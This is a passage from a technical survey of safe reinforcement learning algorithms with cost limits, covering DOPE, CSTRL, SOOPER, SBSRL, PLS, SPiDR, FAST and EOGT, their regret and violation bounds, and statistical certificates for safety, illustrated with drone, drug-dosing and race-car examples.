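$$\Big[\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(V_c^{\pi_k}-\tau\big)\Big]_+ .$$

In this bound, episodes below the limit offset earlier ones above it, so it doesn't limit the violation as defined at the start, which excludes such offsets. The learner is most likely to exceed the limit early on, when optimism gives untried actions low estimated costs.

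### DOPE and later improvements

In *DOPE*, Bura, HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues (2021) implemented OptPess-LP and found that it kept choosing the baseline for long stretches, and that its regret grew in proportion to the number of episodes. Their own algorithm, DOPE (Doubly Optimistic and Pessimistic Exploration), also starts with the baseline and then solves a linear program, but this program chooses the policy together with transition probabilities that are consistent with the data. The program therefore favors a rarely tried action if it might lead to good states.

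This extra optimism could make an unsafe policy look safe. DOPE prevents this with a cost penalty large enough to cover the difference between the chosen transition probabilities and the true ones.

Its regret bound is of order

$$\frac{H^3S}{\tau-c_0}\sqrt{AK},$$

which is lower than that of OptPess-LP by a factor of $\sqrt{S}$. The bound on the number of baseline episodes falls by a factor of $S$. With 100 states, that means a tenth of the regret and a hundredth of the baseline episodes, if constants and logarithms stay the same.

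The improvement in the drone example is larger than these factors suggest. The table shows how many flights with the baseline are enough to ensure that each algorithm's linear program has a solution, using the conditions in the two proofs:

| Slack | OptPess-LP | DOPE |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 110,000 | 5,900 |
| 0.5 | 440,000 | 16,000 |
| 0.25 | 1,750,000 | 46,000 |
| 0.1 | 11,000,000 | 218,000 |

DOPE does so well here because its error bars for transitions are smaller when the transitions are less random, and the drone's moves are deterministic. DOPE's advantage would be smaller if the moves were random.

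Bura and colleagues tested the algorithms on small simulated problems. In one, a wireless base station sent data to a media player with a buffer of 20 packets. The learner tried to keep the buffer from emptying while using the fast service in at most half of the 10 steps on average. Neither DOPE nor OptPess-LP violated the limit, but only DOPE's regret began to level off. An algorithm without pessimism about cost learned faster but violated the limit many times.

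The main tests used quite cautious baselines, with a cost limit 20% of the real one. Less cautious baselines led to slightly lower regret, even though the theoretical bound gets worse as slack shrinks. One likely reason is that a better baseline loses less reward in each episode the learner spends on it. Bura and colleagues conclude that the exact choice of baseline isn't crucial, but they computed these baselines from the true model of each problem, which a real designer wouldn't have.

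*Improved Regret Bound for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) tightens both the reward bonus and the cost penalty. The resulting algorithm, DOPE+, lowers the regret bound by another factor of $\sqrt{H}$, still without violations. If the slack is a fixed share of the episode length, the bound is within a factor of about $\sqrt{S}$ of the known lower bound. DOPE+ had lower regret than DOPE in a test with three states, 30 steps per episode and 200,000 episodes.

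All these algorithms become impractical with very many states, because their linear programs have variables for every state. Kitamura and colleagues replace the linear program with a method whose running time doesn't depend on the number of states, provided that rewards, costs and transitions are linear in known features. In a simpler bandit version, their learner returns to the baseline only when its error bar on the baseline's cost exceeds half the slack. They prove that the number of these returns grows only logarithmically with the length of the run.

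The full algorithm has no violations. Its regret is of order $\sqrt{d^5H^8K}/(\tau-c_0)$ for $d$ features, plus a term proportional to $1/(\tau-c_0)^2$ that hardly grows with $K$. Kitamura and colleagues note that the $\sqrt{K}$ term is divided by the slack in every safe algorithm they compare. Whether a better algorithm could avoid this is an open question.

### Several goals and a coin toss: CSTRL

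*Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Shu and colleagues, 2026) extends the known-baseline approach to problems with several rewards, such as making drone deliveries both fast and quiet. The user gives each goal a weight. A policy's shortfall on a goal is how far it falls below the best value any safe policy could achieve for that goal. The algorithm, CSTRL (Constrained Smooth Tchebycheff Reinforcement Learning), looks for a safe policy that keeps the largest weighted shortfall small.

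CSTRL needs a strictly safe policy $\pi_0$ and its costs, but it doesn't begin with a long run of baseline episodes. In each episode, it computes a candidate policy and the highest total cost $u$ that the data allow for it. If $u$ is above the limit, it tosses a coin and plays $\pi_0$ with probability

$$\frac{u-\tau}{u-c_0}.$$

CSTRL therefore uses the candidate with probability $(\tau-c_0)/(u-c_0)$, as in the mixing formula for bandits. On the drone's first flight, the candidate acts at random and could incur a cost as high as $u = 3$. With $\tau = 1.5$ and $c_0 = 1.0$, CSTRL uses the baseline with probability 75%, which keeps the expected cost at or below $0.75 \times 1 + 0.25 \times 3 = 1.5$.

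With high probability, every policy that CSTRL plays is safe, and so is the one it returns. As with OPLB's lotteries, however, they are safe only on average over the coin toss. OptPess-LP can have a similar problem because its policies may also randomize, but with CSTRL the risk is present from the first episode.

The same guarantee covers per-step limits, again on average over the coin. After $T$ episodes, the final policy's distance from the best safe one shrinks like $1/\sqrt{T}$, but the bound contains a factor of $1/(\tau-c_0)^2$, so halving the slack $\tau-c_0$ could quadruple the distance. The variant PF-CSTRL explores before the user chooses weights, and can then compute a safe policy for any weights without further trials.

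If the baseline's costs are unknown, the learner first measures them by repeating $\pi_0$. With $n$ limits on total cost, this takes at most

$$1 + \frac{8H^2\log(4nT/\delta)}{(\tau-c_0)^2}$$

episodes with high probability, where $\tau - c_0$ is the smallest slack. Here a longer episode makes the measurement harder, as it should. For a million drone flights with a slack of 0.5 and $\delta = 0.01$, the bound is about 5,700 flights.

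### CSTRL-US: learning a baseline first

CSTRL-US ("US" stands for "unknown safe policy") assumes only that a strictly safe policy exists. It begins with a learning phase that ignores reward and looks for a policy with a low cost under every limit.

During this phase, one part of the algorithm chooses policies that lower a weighted sum of the costs, while another shifts the weights towards whichever limits are hardest to meet. For each limit, the algorithm keeps a running total of how far the observed costs have stayed below it, counting episodes above the limit as negative. The phase ends when every total is large enough that chance can't plausibly explain it, so its length depends on the data.

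The new baseline is a uniform random mixture of all the policies from the learning phase. CSTRL-US estimates the mixture's slack and then runs CSTRL with the mixture as $\pi_0$. With high probability, every later policy is safe.

None of the limits is enforced during the learning phase. If this phase lasts $t_s$ episodes, the total violation is at most $Ht_s$ for limits on total cost and $t_s$ for per-step limits. This kind of bound is stronger than OptPess-PrimalDual's because low-cost episodes don't offset violations in other episodes.

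The length of the phase depends on $\rho$, the largest slack any policy achieves. The phase finishes only if the run lasts more than roughly $(H^4S^2A + nH^2)/\rho^2$ episodes. In the drone example with $\rho = 1$, this is about 1,500 flights, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, and each of those flights could exceed the limit by up to 1.5.

The learned baseline also has a weakness that a tested route wouldn't have, because its lottery includes the earliest policies, which the algorithm chose with almost no data. The lottery's average cost is below the limit, but some of these early policies may be unsafe on their own, and CSTRL-US may play them again whenever it falls back on the baseline.

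### Zero violation over a run is a weaker promise

Some papers use "zero violation" for a guarantee that allows unsafe episodes. An example is PMD-PD-Zero, an algorithm that Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Policy Optimization for Constrained MDPs with Provable Fast Global Convergence*, designed for problems without a fixed end, where later costs count for less. It improves a policy step by step and produces a sequence $\pi_1, \dots, \pi_K$. The guarantee is

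$$\Big[\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(V_c^{\pi_k}-\tau\big)\Big]_+ = 0,$$

so the policies respect the limit on average.

Suppose a similar algorithm produced 100 policies for the drone. The first ten have an expected cost of 2.5 and the other 90 have an expected cost of 1.38. The average is 1.492, which is below the limit of 1.5, so the violation over the run is zero if policies below the limit offset those above it. Without that offset, the total violation is 10, because the first ten policies each exceed the limit by 1.0.

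PMD-PD-Zero gets this result by using a slightly stricter limit. The extra margin is proportional to $1/K$, and over enough steps it makes up for the early excess. The algorithm must be given the amount of slack that some policy has, but it doesn't need a safe policy. It starts by choosing actions uniformly at random, which could be dangerous in a real system.

The weaker guarantee may be enough for planning on a computer. PMD-PD-Zero assumes access to the exact expected reward and cost of each policy, so nobody has to try the early policies in the real world. A user could then pick one of the 100 drone policies at random for each flight and meet the limit on average. When the algorithm has to estimate costs from samples, the paper guarantees only that the average violation is below a chosen tolerance.

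## A cautious policy from simulators or past data

The algorithms for limits on total cost need a safe policy to start from. A designer with no policy already in use has to build one from a simulator or from records of past behaviour, and either can misrepresent the real system.

In *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, Wendl, As and colleagues (2026) call such a baseline $\pi_0$ a policy prior. With a simulator, the designer assumes that the real system differs from the simulated one by at most a known amount, and trains a policy that is safe for every system within that range. With past data, the designer fits a model to the data and trains a policy on the model, with a penalty for entering situations that the data cover poorly. The resulting policy is cautious because it has to be safe for many possible systems, not just the real one.

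### When SOOPER hands control back

Wendl and colleagues' algorithm is called SOOPER (Safe Online Optimism for Pessimistic Expansion in RL). The limit $\tau$ applies to an episode's expected total cost. (Later costs count for less in their model, but the examples here ignore this.) From all past episodes, SOOPER learns a model that predicts the next state and gives an error bar for each prediction. Before it takes an action $a$ in state $s$, it checks whether

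$$\text{cost so far} + \text{highest plausible cost of taking } a \text{ and then following } \pi_0 \;<\; \tau.$$

If so, it takes the action. Otherwise, $\pi_0$ controls the rest of the episode.

Suppose a drone has a cost limit of 1.5 and has used 0.6 of it when it evaluates a shortcut. The model predicts that the shortcut, followed by the cautious route home, would add 0.5, and uncertainty could add another 0.3. The total is 1.4, so the drone takes the shortcut. If uncertainty could add 0.5, the total would be 1.6 and the drone would follow $\pi_0$ instead. More flights reduce the uncertainty, so the shortcut may become available later. OptPess-LP has to choose a policy for the whole episode, whereas SOOPER can leave the baseline and return to it partway through.

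Searching every plausible model for the highest cost is intractable, so SOOPER simulates the average model and adds a penalty to each step's cost in proportion to the error bar. The proof requires a very large weight on the error bar. For a car with seven state variables, costs up to 1, noise of scale 0.1 and a discount factor of 0.99, the weight is more than 3,600, so an error bar of 0.001 would add more than 3.6 to the cost of one step. In practice, the weight is a tuning parameter.

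SOOPER improves its policy by practising in the learned model. A practice episode ends as soon as the safety check would hand control to $\pi_0$, and the learner receives a pessimistic estimate of the reward that $\pi_0$ would get from there. The learner therefore has a reason to avoid the handover when it can safely get more reward by itself. A bonus for visiting uncertain states encourages exploration. The practice problem has no cost limit, so ordinary reinforcement learning methods can solve it.

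### What the proofs assume about the prior

With probability at least $1-\delta$, the expected cost stays within the limit in every episode. This guarantee requires that the model's error bars contain the true dynamics and that $\pi_0$ is safe for every system the designer considered possible at the start.

The safety proof also requires $\pi_0$ to be safe from each starting state, although the limit applies to the average over starting states. Suppose $\pi_0$ costs 0.4 from half of the starting states and 2.2 from the rest. Its average cost is 1.3, below the limit of 1.5. But from the low-cost starting states, SOOPER's check lets the learner incur a cost of almost 1.5, which could raise the average to about 1.85.

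For the regret bound, Wendl and colleagues assume that $\pi_0$ costs no more than the best safe policy from *every* state. Without this assumption, the check could interrupt the best policy even if the learner knew the dynamics perfectly, because it always calculates cost as if $\pi_0$ will finish the episode. They also assume that the best safe policy costs strictly less than $\tau$, so $\pi_0$ must have some slack. The bound doesn't show how regret depends on the size of that slack.

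Regret over $N$ episodes is at most of order $\Gamma^{7/2}\sqrt{N}$, where $\Gamma$ measures how much the data could reveal about the dynamics. Ignoring constants, this bound is less than $N$ for a million episodes only if $\Gamma$ is below about 7. A linear model with a single feature and noise of scale 1 already has a $\Gamma$ of about 8.

The bound also seems to need costs that depend little on chance, because the safety check counts the cost that actually occurred. Suppose gusts of wind add a cost of 3 on half of all flights, whatever the drone does, and the limit is 1.6. Flying fast adds no cost, so the best safe policy always flies fast, at an average cost of 1.5. But after a gust, the cost so far is already above the limit, so SOOPER has to follow the slower $\pi_0$ for the rest of the flight. More data wouldn't change this, so regret would grow in proportion to $N$.

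### Tests in simulation and on a race car

Wendl and colleagues trained priors in simulators with the wrong dynamics, such as a pole of the wrong length, and then let SOOPER learn under the correct dynamics. They compared it with SAILR, which also switches to a backup policy, and with two standard approaches to constrained problems, CRPO and a primal-dual method, which don't guarantee safety during learning. All methods started from the same prior. SOOPER stayed within the limit in all five tasks, and no other method that did so earned clearly more reward. It also stayed within the limit in a navigation task where the prior came from two million recorded steps, and in a task where the only observations were camera images.

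Other tests show that the prior can speed up learning as well as serve as a fallback. In one navigation task, the researchers halved the radius of the goal. A hand-written braking policy also kept the robot safe, but the robot learned more slowly with it than with a prior trained on the larger goal. Learners that used a backup policy but otherwise started from scratch didn't solve the task within 200 episodes.

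The hardware test used a small, fast, remote-controlled car that made 60 control decisions per second and had to reach a goal behind three tyres. Its prior came from a physics simulator. The cost was mainly the kinetic energy lost in collisions, and the limit allowed the car to touch a tyre gently. By the end of training, the car earned about twice the prior's reward. Its average cost over five runs stayed within the limit throughout training.

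The researchers repeated the test with a prior trained on 25,000 recorded steps, about ten minutes of driving, and the car again improved while staying within the limit. This prior still depended indirectly on the simulator, because the simulator-trained policy had driven the car to collect those steps. All of these tests used groups of neural networks to estimate uncertainty. The networks' error bars worked well but lack the guarantee that the theorem assumes.

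### Starting from a model instead of a policy

The SBSRL algorithm in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) starts from an approximate model of the dynamics and a bound $B$ on the model's error. The model can come from a simulator or past data. At least one policy must have positive slack under every system that the bound allows, but the designer doesn't have to supply a policy because the algorithm finds a suitable one itself.

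SBSRL draws many random versions of the dynamics and plays only policies that are safe in all of them, with a small extra margin. It requires each policy to collect a minimum amount of new information, and it stops exploring when no safe policy can do so. With probability at least $1-2\delta$, every policy it plays is safe. The two $\delta$ terms cover the chance that the error bars are wrong and the chance that none of the random versions is close to the true dynamics.

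The theory requires an impractical number of versions. With four state variables, $B = 2$ and $\delta = 0.01$, the formula gives at least 13,700, before accounting for how close one of them has to be. For episodes of 100 steps with costs up to 1, noise of scale 0.1 and a slack of 1, that version may be off by at most 0.000005. The experiments used 30 versions, or five with neural networks, and Vignola and colleagues say their theorems don't cover the neural-network variant.

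That version ran on the same kind of race car. It started from 25,000 steps recorded by a safe but mediocre policy, and in 75 episodes it improved on that policy while staying within the limit. A variant that used only the average prediction incurred higher costs. In simulated comparisons with SOOPER and other methods, SBSRL stayed safe in every episode and earned more reward than the other safe methods.

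In *A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Wachi, Miyaguchi and colleagues (2025) start from a log of past episodes. Their method, PLS (Provably Lifetime Safe RL), trains a policy that takes a target total reward and a target total cost as inputs and imitates the recorded episodes that came close to them. Training is safe because it uses only the log. During deployment, PLS adjusts these targets and tries only pairs that a statistical model predicts to be safe.

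PLS therefore needs one pair of targets that is known to be safe. Wachi and colleagues consider this a mild assumption, because the designer can choose low targets. Their experiments started with a target cost between 0 and 5 when the limit was 20 or 40. But they show that the actual cost can be well above the target, so a low target is a sensible first guess that still needs to be tested.

PLS was the only one of seven methods that met the cost limit in all nine simulated robot tasks. In one task, the same kind of policy had a cost of 2.23 times the limit when its target cost was set to the limit, and 0.77 times the limit after PLS adjusted the targets. A few of the policies PLS tried while adjusting them were unsafe. The safety proof needs a bound on how quickly cost changes with the targets. The experiments set this bound to zero, so they don't test the guarantee exactly as stated.

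### The gap between simulator and reality

A policy can meet the limit in a simulator and break it in reality because small errors add up over many steps. As, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *SPiDR*, prove that

$$\text{real cost} \;\le\; \text{simulated cost} + \frac{\gamma L}{1-\gamma} \times \text{average prediction error per step}.$$

Here $\gamma$ is the discount factor and $L$ limits how much the future cost can change when the state changes slightly. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $L = 1$, an average error of 0.01 can add 0.99 to the total cost. A policy with a simulated cost of 0.8 could then have a real cost of up to 1.79, above a limit of 1.5.

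Measuring the prediction error requires real data, so SPiDR estimates it. It runs many simulators with different physical settings and adds a penalty to the cost wherever their predictions differ. Wendl and colleagues used this method to train the priors for their simulated tasks. The simulators can still share an error. If none of them models how tyres slip, for example, they may all predict a turn that a real car couldn't make. SPiDR's safety proof therefore assumes that the simulators are close enough to reality.

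SPiDR policies trained only in simulation met the limit on the real race car and on a real four-legged robot. Without the penalty, policies trained with varied physical settings met the limit in simulation but exceeded it by a wide margin on both robots. The four-legged robot never fell with SPiDR, but each policy had only ten trials. Ten trials without a fall are consistent with a fall rate of up to 26% at 95% confidence.

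Statistical tests in a simulator don't guarantee that a policy is safe in the real world either. *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment* (2026) uses simulated tests to verify the region in which a policy is safe. For a simulated drone, this region was 224 times as large as the one from a standard control method. The policies also worked well on real hardware, but the paper leaves a closer link between the simulated tests and real-world guarantees to future work.

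### States missing from the data

A log comes from the real system, but it contains only what happened during the recording period. Suppose a dangerous situation arises in one episode out of 500. There is a 13.5% chance that a log of 1,000 episodes contains no examples of it, yet the situation would occur about 20 times in the next 10,000 episodes.

A cautious policy can avoid actions that are missing from its data. If doctors never gave a high dose, for example, the records contain nothing about its side effects, but the policy can keep to lower doses. The penalties used to train SOOPER's data-based priors encourage policies to avoid such actions. Other gaps arise by chance. A driving log may include no icy days, and a policy trained on it can't prevent ice from appearing on the car's route.

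PLS has a similar limitation. Its theory assumes that episodes with the chosen targets have a positive probability of appearing in the log. If every recorded episode with a high reward also had a high cost, the policy has no examples to imitate when the targets are high reward and low cost.

### What 300 clean episodes prove

Real trials of the finished policy can test it without relying on the simulator or the log. Suppose a baseline completes 300 independent episodes without a violation. If its true violation rate were 1%, the chance of this result would be

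$$0.99^{300} \approx 0.049.$$

The trials therefore support a violation rate below about 1% at 95% confidence, but they don't show that the rate is zero. A policy that violates the limit in one of every 1,000 episodes on average would pass the same test 74% of the time. To support a rate below 0.1%, the designer would need about 3,000 episodes without a violation.

As with the seed for LSVI-NEW, trials without a violation can't establish that a policy never violates the limit. Trials are more useful when the limit applies to the average cost. For results between 0 and 1, *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Certificates* (Chen and Weng, 2026) gives the usual error bar for the average of $n$ trials, $\sqrt{\log(2/\alpha)/(2n)}$, where $\alpha$ is the allowed chance that the interval misses the true average. For costs between 0 and 3, the error bar is three times as large. If 300 drone flights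 with costs in that range average 1.0, the error bar at $\alpha = 0.05$ is 0.24. The designer can then set $c_0$ to 1.24, which leaves a slack of 0.26 under a limit of 1.5.

The learner's safety theorem treats this value of $c_0$ as a fact. If the true cost is higher, the theorem doesn't apply, and this can happen with probability up to $\alpha$. Even if the value is right, the learner's own confidence sets can fail with probability up to $\delta$. The combined guarantee is therefore

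$$1 - (\alpha + \delta),$$

or 94% for $\alpha = 0.05$ and $\delta = 0.01$, although the theorem on its own promises 99%. A longer run doesn't reduce $\alpha$, because the learner never questions what it was told about the baseline. To get 99% overall, the designer could set both probabilities to 0.005, which takes about 490 flights for the same error bar.

The trials also have to resemble the conditions of use. Three hundred flights in calm weather say little about flights in a storm.

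### Stopping rules and bets

A designer can also invalidate a certificate by deciding when to stop testing based on the results. If the designer restarts the count after every violation and stops at 300 clean episodes in a row, any policy with a violation rate below 100% will eventually pass. Testing many candidates also makes it more likely that an unsafe policy passes. If 20 unsafe policies each have a 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one does is 64%.

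Chen and Weng avoid the stopping problem with a certificate that remains valid however often the designer checks it. The designer starts with one unit of imaginary money and bets against a claim, such as "the violation rate is at least 1%". If the claim is true, the money isn't expected to grow, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 units is at most 5%. The designer can therefore reject the claim if the money reaches 20 units.

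If the designer bets everything each time, reaching 20 units takes 299 clean episodes, about the same as before, but a single violation loses all the money. Betting half the money each time limits the loss from a violation to half, but reaching 20 units then takes 595 clean episodes.

Simulators can help choose the bets. Chen and Weng give more weight to simulators that predicted earlier trials well, but only real results change the amount of money, so a poor simulator can make the certificate less precise but not invalid. In their tests, the method's certificates were about 52% narrower on average than those of other methods, and about 32% narrower with 30 or fewer trials. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) instead runs some of the same trials in simulation and in reality to measure the simulator's bias. Chen and Weng note that such matched trials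 can be hard to arrange.

All these certificates describe a policy that runs from the start of an episode. That suits OptPess-LP, which plays its baseline for whole episodes. SOOPER may switch to $\pi_0$ partway through an episode, in a state that $\pi_0$ would never have reached on its own. For example, a driving policy that always drove slowly in its trials may have to take over at high speed. SOOPER then depends on its learned model to predict what $\pi_0$ will cost from that state, and 300 clean episodes run from the start don't test that prediction.

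## Searching for a safe action first: FAST

A designer with no trusted strategy, simulator or log can let the learner find its own baseline by trial and error. Some of the trials will break the limit, so this approach gives up the requirement to stay safe from the first round onward.

*Feasible Action Search for Bandit Linear Programs via Thompson Sampling* (Gangrade, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2025) treats the search for a safe action as a separate problem. Its algorithm, FAST, ignores reward. It tries actions, observes a noisy cost for each limit, and then either returns an action with nearly the largest possible slack or reports that no action is safe.

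With $m$ limits, an action's slack is its smallest distance below any of them, and the best slack is

$$M = \max_a \min_{i} \big(\tau_i - \langle a, \gamma_i\rangle\big).$$

If $M$ is negative, no action is safe. Suppose every patient must receive drug A, drug B or a blend, and each of two side effects has a limit of 0.5:

| Treatment | Side effect 1 | Side effect 2 | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug A | 0.1 | 0.7 | −0.2 |
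| Drug B | 0.6 | 0.2 | −0.1 |
| 40% A, 60% B | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.1 |

Neither drug is safe alone, but the blend is. No other blend has more slack, so $M = 0.1$. A designer who tested only the two pure drugs would wrongly conclude that no safe option exists.

### How FAST chooses each trial

In each round, the learner takes these steps:

1. It estimates the cost vectors from its past trials.
2. It adds random noise to the estimates, with more noise in directions it has explored less.
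3. It plays the action that has the most slack under the altered estimates.
4. It records the new cost readings and stops if the evidence is sufficient.

The third step amounts to a game in which one player picks an action and an opponent picks the limit under which that action has the least slack. If the action set has flat sides, the learner can solve the game with a linear program that finds the largest number $z$ such that some action has a slack of at least $z$ under every limit.

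The noise makes the learner explore. Suppose its estimates in the drug example are already correct but still uncertain. A draw that lowers both of drug A's costs by 0.6 and raises both of drug B's by 0.2 makes drug A alone look best. The learner gives drug A, and the patient's second side effect is 0.2 above the limit. The noise shrinks as data accumulate. Once the changes to the two drugs' costs differ by less than 0.5, the learner always picks the 40% blend.

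These draws change a drug's two costs by the same amount because FAST, like S-COLTS, uses coupled noise, in which one random vector moves all the cost estimates together. In simple experiments with S-COLTS's version of the problem, Gangrade and Saligrama found that useful draws became rarer as the number of limits grew if each limit had separate noise.

The evidence is sufficient when it bounds an action's slack relative to $M$. If the data show that the blend has a slack of at least 0.08 and that no treatment has more than 0.1, the blend has at least 80% of the best slack, which meets a tolerance of $\varepsilon = 0.2$. If the data show that every treatment has negative slack, the learner can report that no safe action exists.

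### The length and cost of the search

Gangrade and colleagues prove that FAST either correctly detects that no action is safe or finds an action with a slack of at least $(1-\varepsilon)M$. Up to logarithms, the number of steps and the safety cost, meaning the total violation during the search, are at most of order

$$\frac{d^3}{\varepsilon^2 M^2} \quad\text{steps} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{d^3}{|M|} \quad\text{total violation}.$$

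Halving $M$ therefore quadruples the steps and doubles the violation. Doubling the number of dimensions multiplies both by eight. For $d = 5$ and $\varepsilon = 0.5$, leaving out constants and logarithms, the bounds are:

| Best slack $M$ | Steps | Total violation | Violation per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 3,125 | 313 | 0.1 |
| 0.2 | 12,500 | 625 | 0.05 |
| 0.1 | 50,000 | 1,250 | 0.025 |

A rough calculation explains both rates when a safe action exists. In each round, the chosen action's slack falls short of $M$ by at most about its error bar $e_t$. The squared error bars sum to about $d^3$ over the whole run, ignoring logarithmic factors. The average shortfall after $n$ rounds is therefore at most about $\sqrt{d^3/n}$, which drops to $\varepsilon M$ when $n = d^3/(\varepsilon^2M^2)$.

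An action breaks a limit only if its shortfall $e_t$ is larger than $M$. The violation is then less than $e_t$, which is less than $e_t^2/M$, so the total violation is at most about $d^3/M$. The tolerance $\varepsilon$ doesn't appear in this bound because the extra steps needed for a more precise answer mostly use actions that are already safe.

If no action is safe, every trial exceeds some limit by at least $|M|$. To keep the total violation within $d^3/|M|$, the learner must therefore detect within about $d^3/M^2$ trials that no action is safe.

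The designer doesn't know $M$ beforehand, so can't tell how long the search will take. If $M$ is zero, both bounds are infinite. A fixed budget avoids an endless search but may end without an answer. With the settings in the table, 50,000 steps without a result would suggest only that the best slack is within about 0.1 of zero.

### Using the result as a baseline

After the search, an algorithm such as S-COLTS or OPLB can take the new action as its $a_0$. It has a slack of at least $(1-\varepsilon)M$, so for a fixed $\varepsilon$ such as 0.5, the regret over $T$ rounds is at most of order

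$$\sqrt{\frac{d^3T}{M^2}},$$

plus the reward lost during the search, which doesn't depend on $T$. All the violation occurs in the search, provided that the search result and the later confidence sets are correct. With $d = 5$ and $M = 0.2$, the violation bound is about 625 whether the run lasts a million rounds or a hundred million, while the regret bound rises from about 56,000 to 560,000. According to Gangrade and colleagues, this was the first approach to combine such a regret bound with constant violation when no safe action is known beforehand. Algorithms that skip the search typically have a violation that keeps growing with $T$.

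A precise search is rarely worthwhile for this purpose. Lowering $\varepsilon$ from 0.5 to 0.1 raises the guaranteed slack from $0.5M$ to $0.9M$, but the search takes 25 times as long (312,500 steps instead of 12,500 in the example with $M = 0.2$).

FAST ignores reward, so the safest action isn't always the best baseline either. In the earlier comparison of medical baselines, FAST would choose no treatment over the standard treatment, although the standard treatment was the better baseline for long runs.

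CSTRL-US uses a similar two-stage plan for policies. Its bound on violation during the learning phase assumes the worst possible violation in every episode, whereas the bound for FAST accounts for later trials being mostly safe.

### Testing only whether a safe action exists

FAST followed *Testing the Feasibility of Linear Programs with Bandit Feedback* (Gangrade, Saligrama and colleagues, 2024), which addressed the simpler question of whether a linear bandit problem has any safe action. Gangrade and colleagues point out that constrained bandit algorithms assume one exists, even though the costs are unknown. A designer who learned that none exists could look for new options instead of running such an algorithm. In 2018, Katz-Samuels and Scott had already studied how to identify, within a fixed number of trials, which of a finite set of options meet known limits, a problem they called *Feasible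 Arm Identification*.

EOGT (Ellipsoidal Optimistic-Greedy Test) uses optimism instead of random noise. In each round, it considers every set of cost vectors consistent with the data and picks the action that could have the most slack. It identifies which limit would be tightest for that action, plays the action, and adds the observed slack under that one limit to a running total.

After $t$ rounds, the total eventually grows like $Mt$ if a safe action exists and falls at least as fast as $-|M|t$ if none does. The test stops when the total is further from zero than the sum of the error bars plus an allowance for noise, and the total's sign then indicates whether a safe action exists. This threshold grows only roughly like $\sqrt{t}$, so the test eventually stops whenever $M$ is nonzero. Its answer is wrong with probability at most $\delta$.

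The expected number of steps is at most of order $d^2/M^2$, ignoring logarithmic factors and a smaller term that depends on $\delta$ and the number of limits. Any reliable test needs at least about $d/M^2$ steps on some problems. For example, if only one of $d$ separate options is safe and the learner doesn't know which, it has to try most of them, and each takes about $1/M^2$ trials to judge.

These rates leave out constants that can be very large. With noise of scale 1, $d = 5$ and $M = 0.2$, $d^2/M^2$ is 625, but the explicit bound in the paper's appendix is about 72 million. The proof isn't designed to keep the constants small. Figures without constants, including those for FAST above, show how the number of trials scales, but a designer can't use them to estimate how many trials to plan for.

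Testing is still much quicker than finding the best safe action, because $M$ depends on the safest option and the best one is often close to the limit. The 2024 paper's example is a crowdsourcing project with a minimum quality score. If the minimum is 0.8, confirming that a worker with a true score of 0.81 qualifies takes about 225 times as many samples as confirming it for a worker with a true score of 0.95. One excellent worker is enough to show that the project is possible, but the cheapest safe team may include many borderline workers.

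### Simulations and computing time

Gangrade and colleagues simulated EOGT with two limits and noise of scale 0.1. They varied the number of dimensions from 2 to 10 while holding the size of $M$ at about 0.71, then varied the size of $M$ from 0.2 to 1 in four dimensions. They tested problems with and without a safe action and averaged the results over 50 runs. The test never gave a wrong answer, although its setting allowed errors in 10% of runs, which suggests that it runs longer than necessary.

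A shortcut is to check the average of all the actions played so far. If even the lowest plausible slack of this average is positive, a safe action exists and the test can stop. In experiments where there was a safe action, the test typically took less than a tenth as many steps with the shortcut. The theory doesn't explain why it helps so much.

If the action set is convex, the average is itself an available action, so the shortcut also supplies a safe action. But that action's slack may be barely above zero, which is enough to show that a safe action exists and leaves a later learner almost no room to explore. FAST guarantees a slack close to $M$, which is more useful for exploration.

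EOGT's main weakness is computation, because finding its optimistic action exactly is intractable. The simulated version used a simpler confidence set and checked each of its $(2d)^m$ corner points. With ten dimensions and two limits there are 400 points per round, but with nine dimensions and nine limits there are about 200 billion. The simpler set also raises the expected number of steps to about $d^3/M^2$, the same order as FAST for a fixed tolerance. FAST doesn't have to check the corner points one by one. Gangrade and colleagues say that earlier methods would have needed days or years of computation to choose which processes to try, and that FAST reduces this to seconds.

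A search can also take far longer than its average. The 2024 paper's bound on EOGT does not rule out occasional very long runs, so the paper offers a variant that explores more. Very long runs are exponentially unlikely with this variant, but the bound on its average run length is again about $d^3/M^2$. The variant may suit a laboratory that has booked a test site for a fixed period.

### When a trial that breaks the limit is acceptable

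FAST plays unsafe actions during its search. It has to risk this because, before the first trial, it has no more information than the learner in the two-world example. The guarantee limits the total violation but not the size of any one violation, so the first trial could be the most dangerous action available.

Searching for a safe action by trial and error may be acceptable when failures are small and reversible. *Feasible Bidding Strategies through Pure-Exploration Bandits*, by Katz-Samuels and Bagherjeiran, looks for advertising strategies that meet several business goals at once. A strategy that misses one of these goals for an afternoon wastes some money. A factory can test machine settings and throw away the faulty parts, and a crowdsourcing company can have poor work redone. In each case, someone can supervise the trials and keep bad results away from customers.

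The search is not acceptable for an untested drug that could cause permanent harm, or for a controller on a power grid that supplies a hospital, because a single trial could be fatal even if the average violation is low. The designer could remove the most dangerous actions before the search, but that requires some of the prior knowledge that the search was supposed to replace. Removing actions could also eliminate the safest one and so reduce $M$.

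In such cases, the search itself has to be safe. *Best Arm Identification with Safety Constraints* (2021) studies a learner that looks for the best of several drugs and must keep every dose within a safe range that it doesn't know in advance. By the first-round argument, this learner needs a starting dose it knows is safe.

Supervision can also distort the search. If a safety driver brakes before a test car leaves its lane, the trial does no harm, but the recorded cost may be close to zero. The learner would then treat the manoeuvre as safe and might choose it as the baseline. To avoid this, the supervisor has to record an estimate of the manoeuvre's cost without the intervention.

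## Learning with no known safe action: LSVI-AE and R-COLTS

A learner can also skip the search for a baseline and pursue reward from the first round. It will then sometimes exceed the limit, and the only guarantee is that the total violation grows more slowly than the number of rounds.

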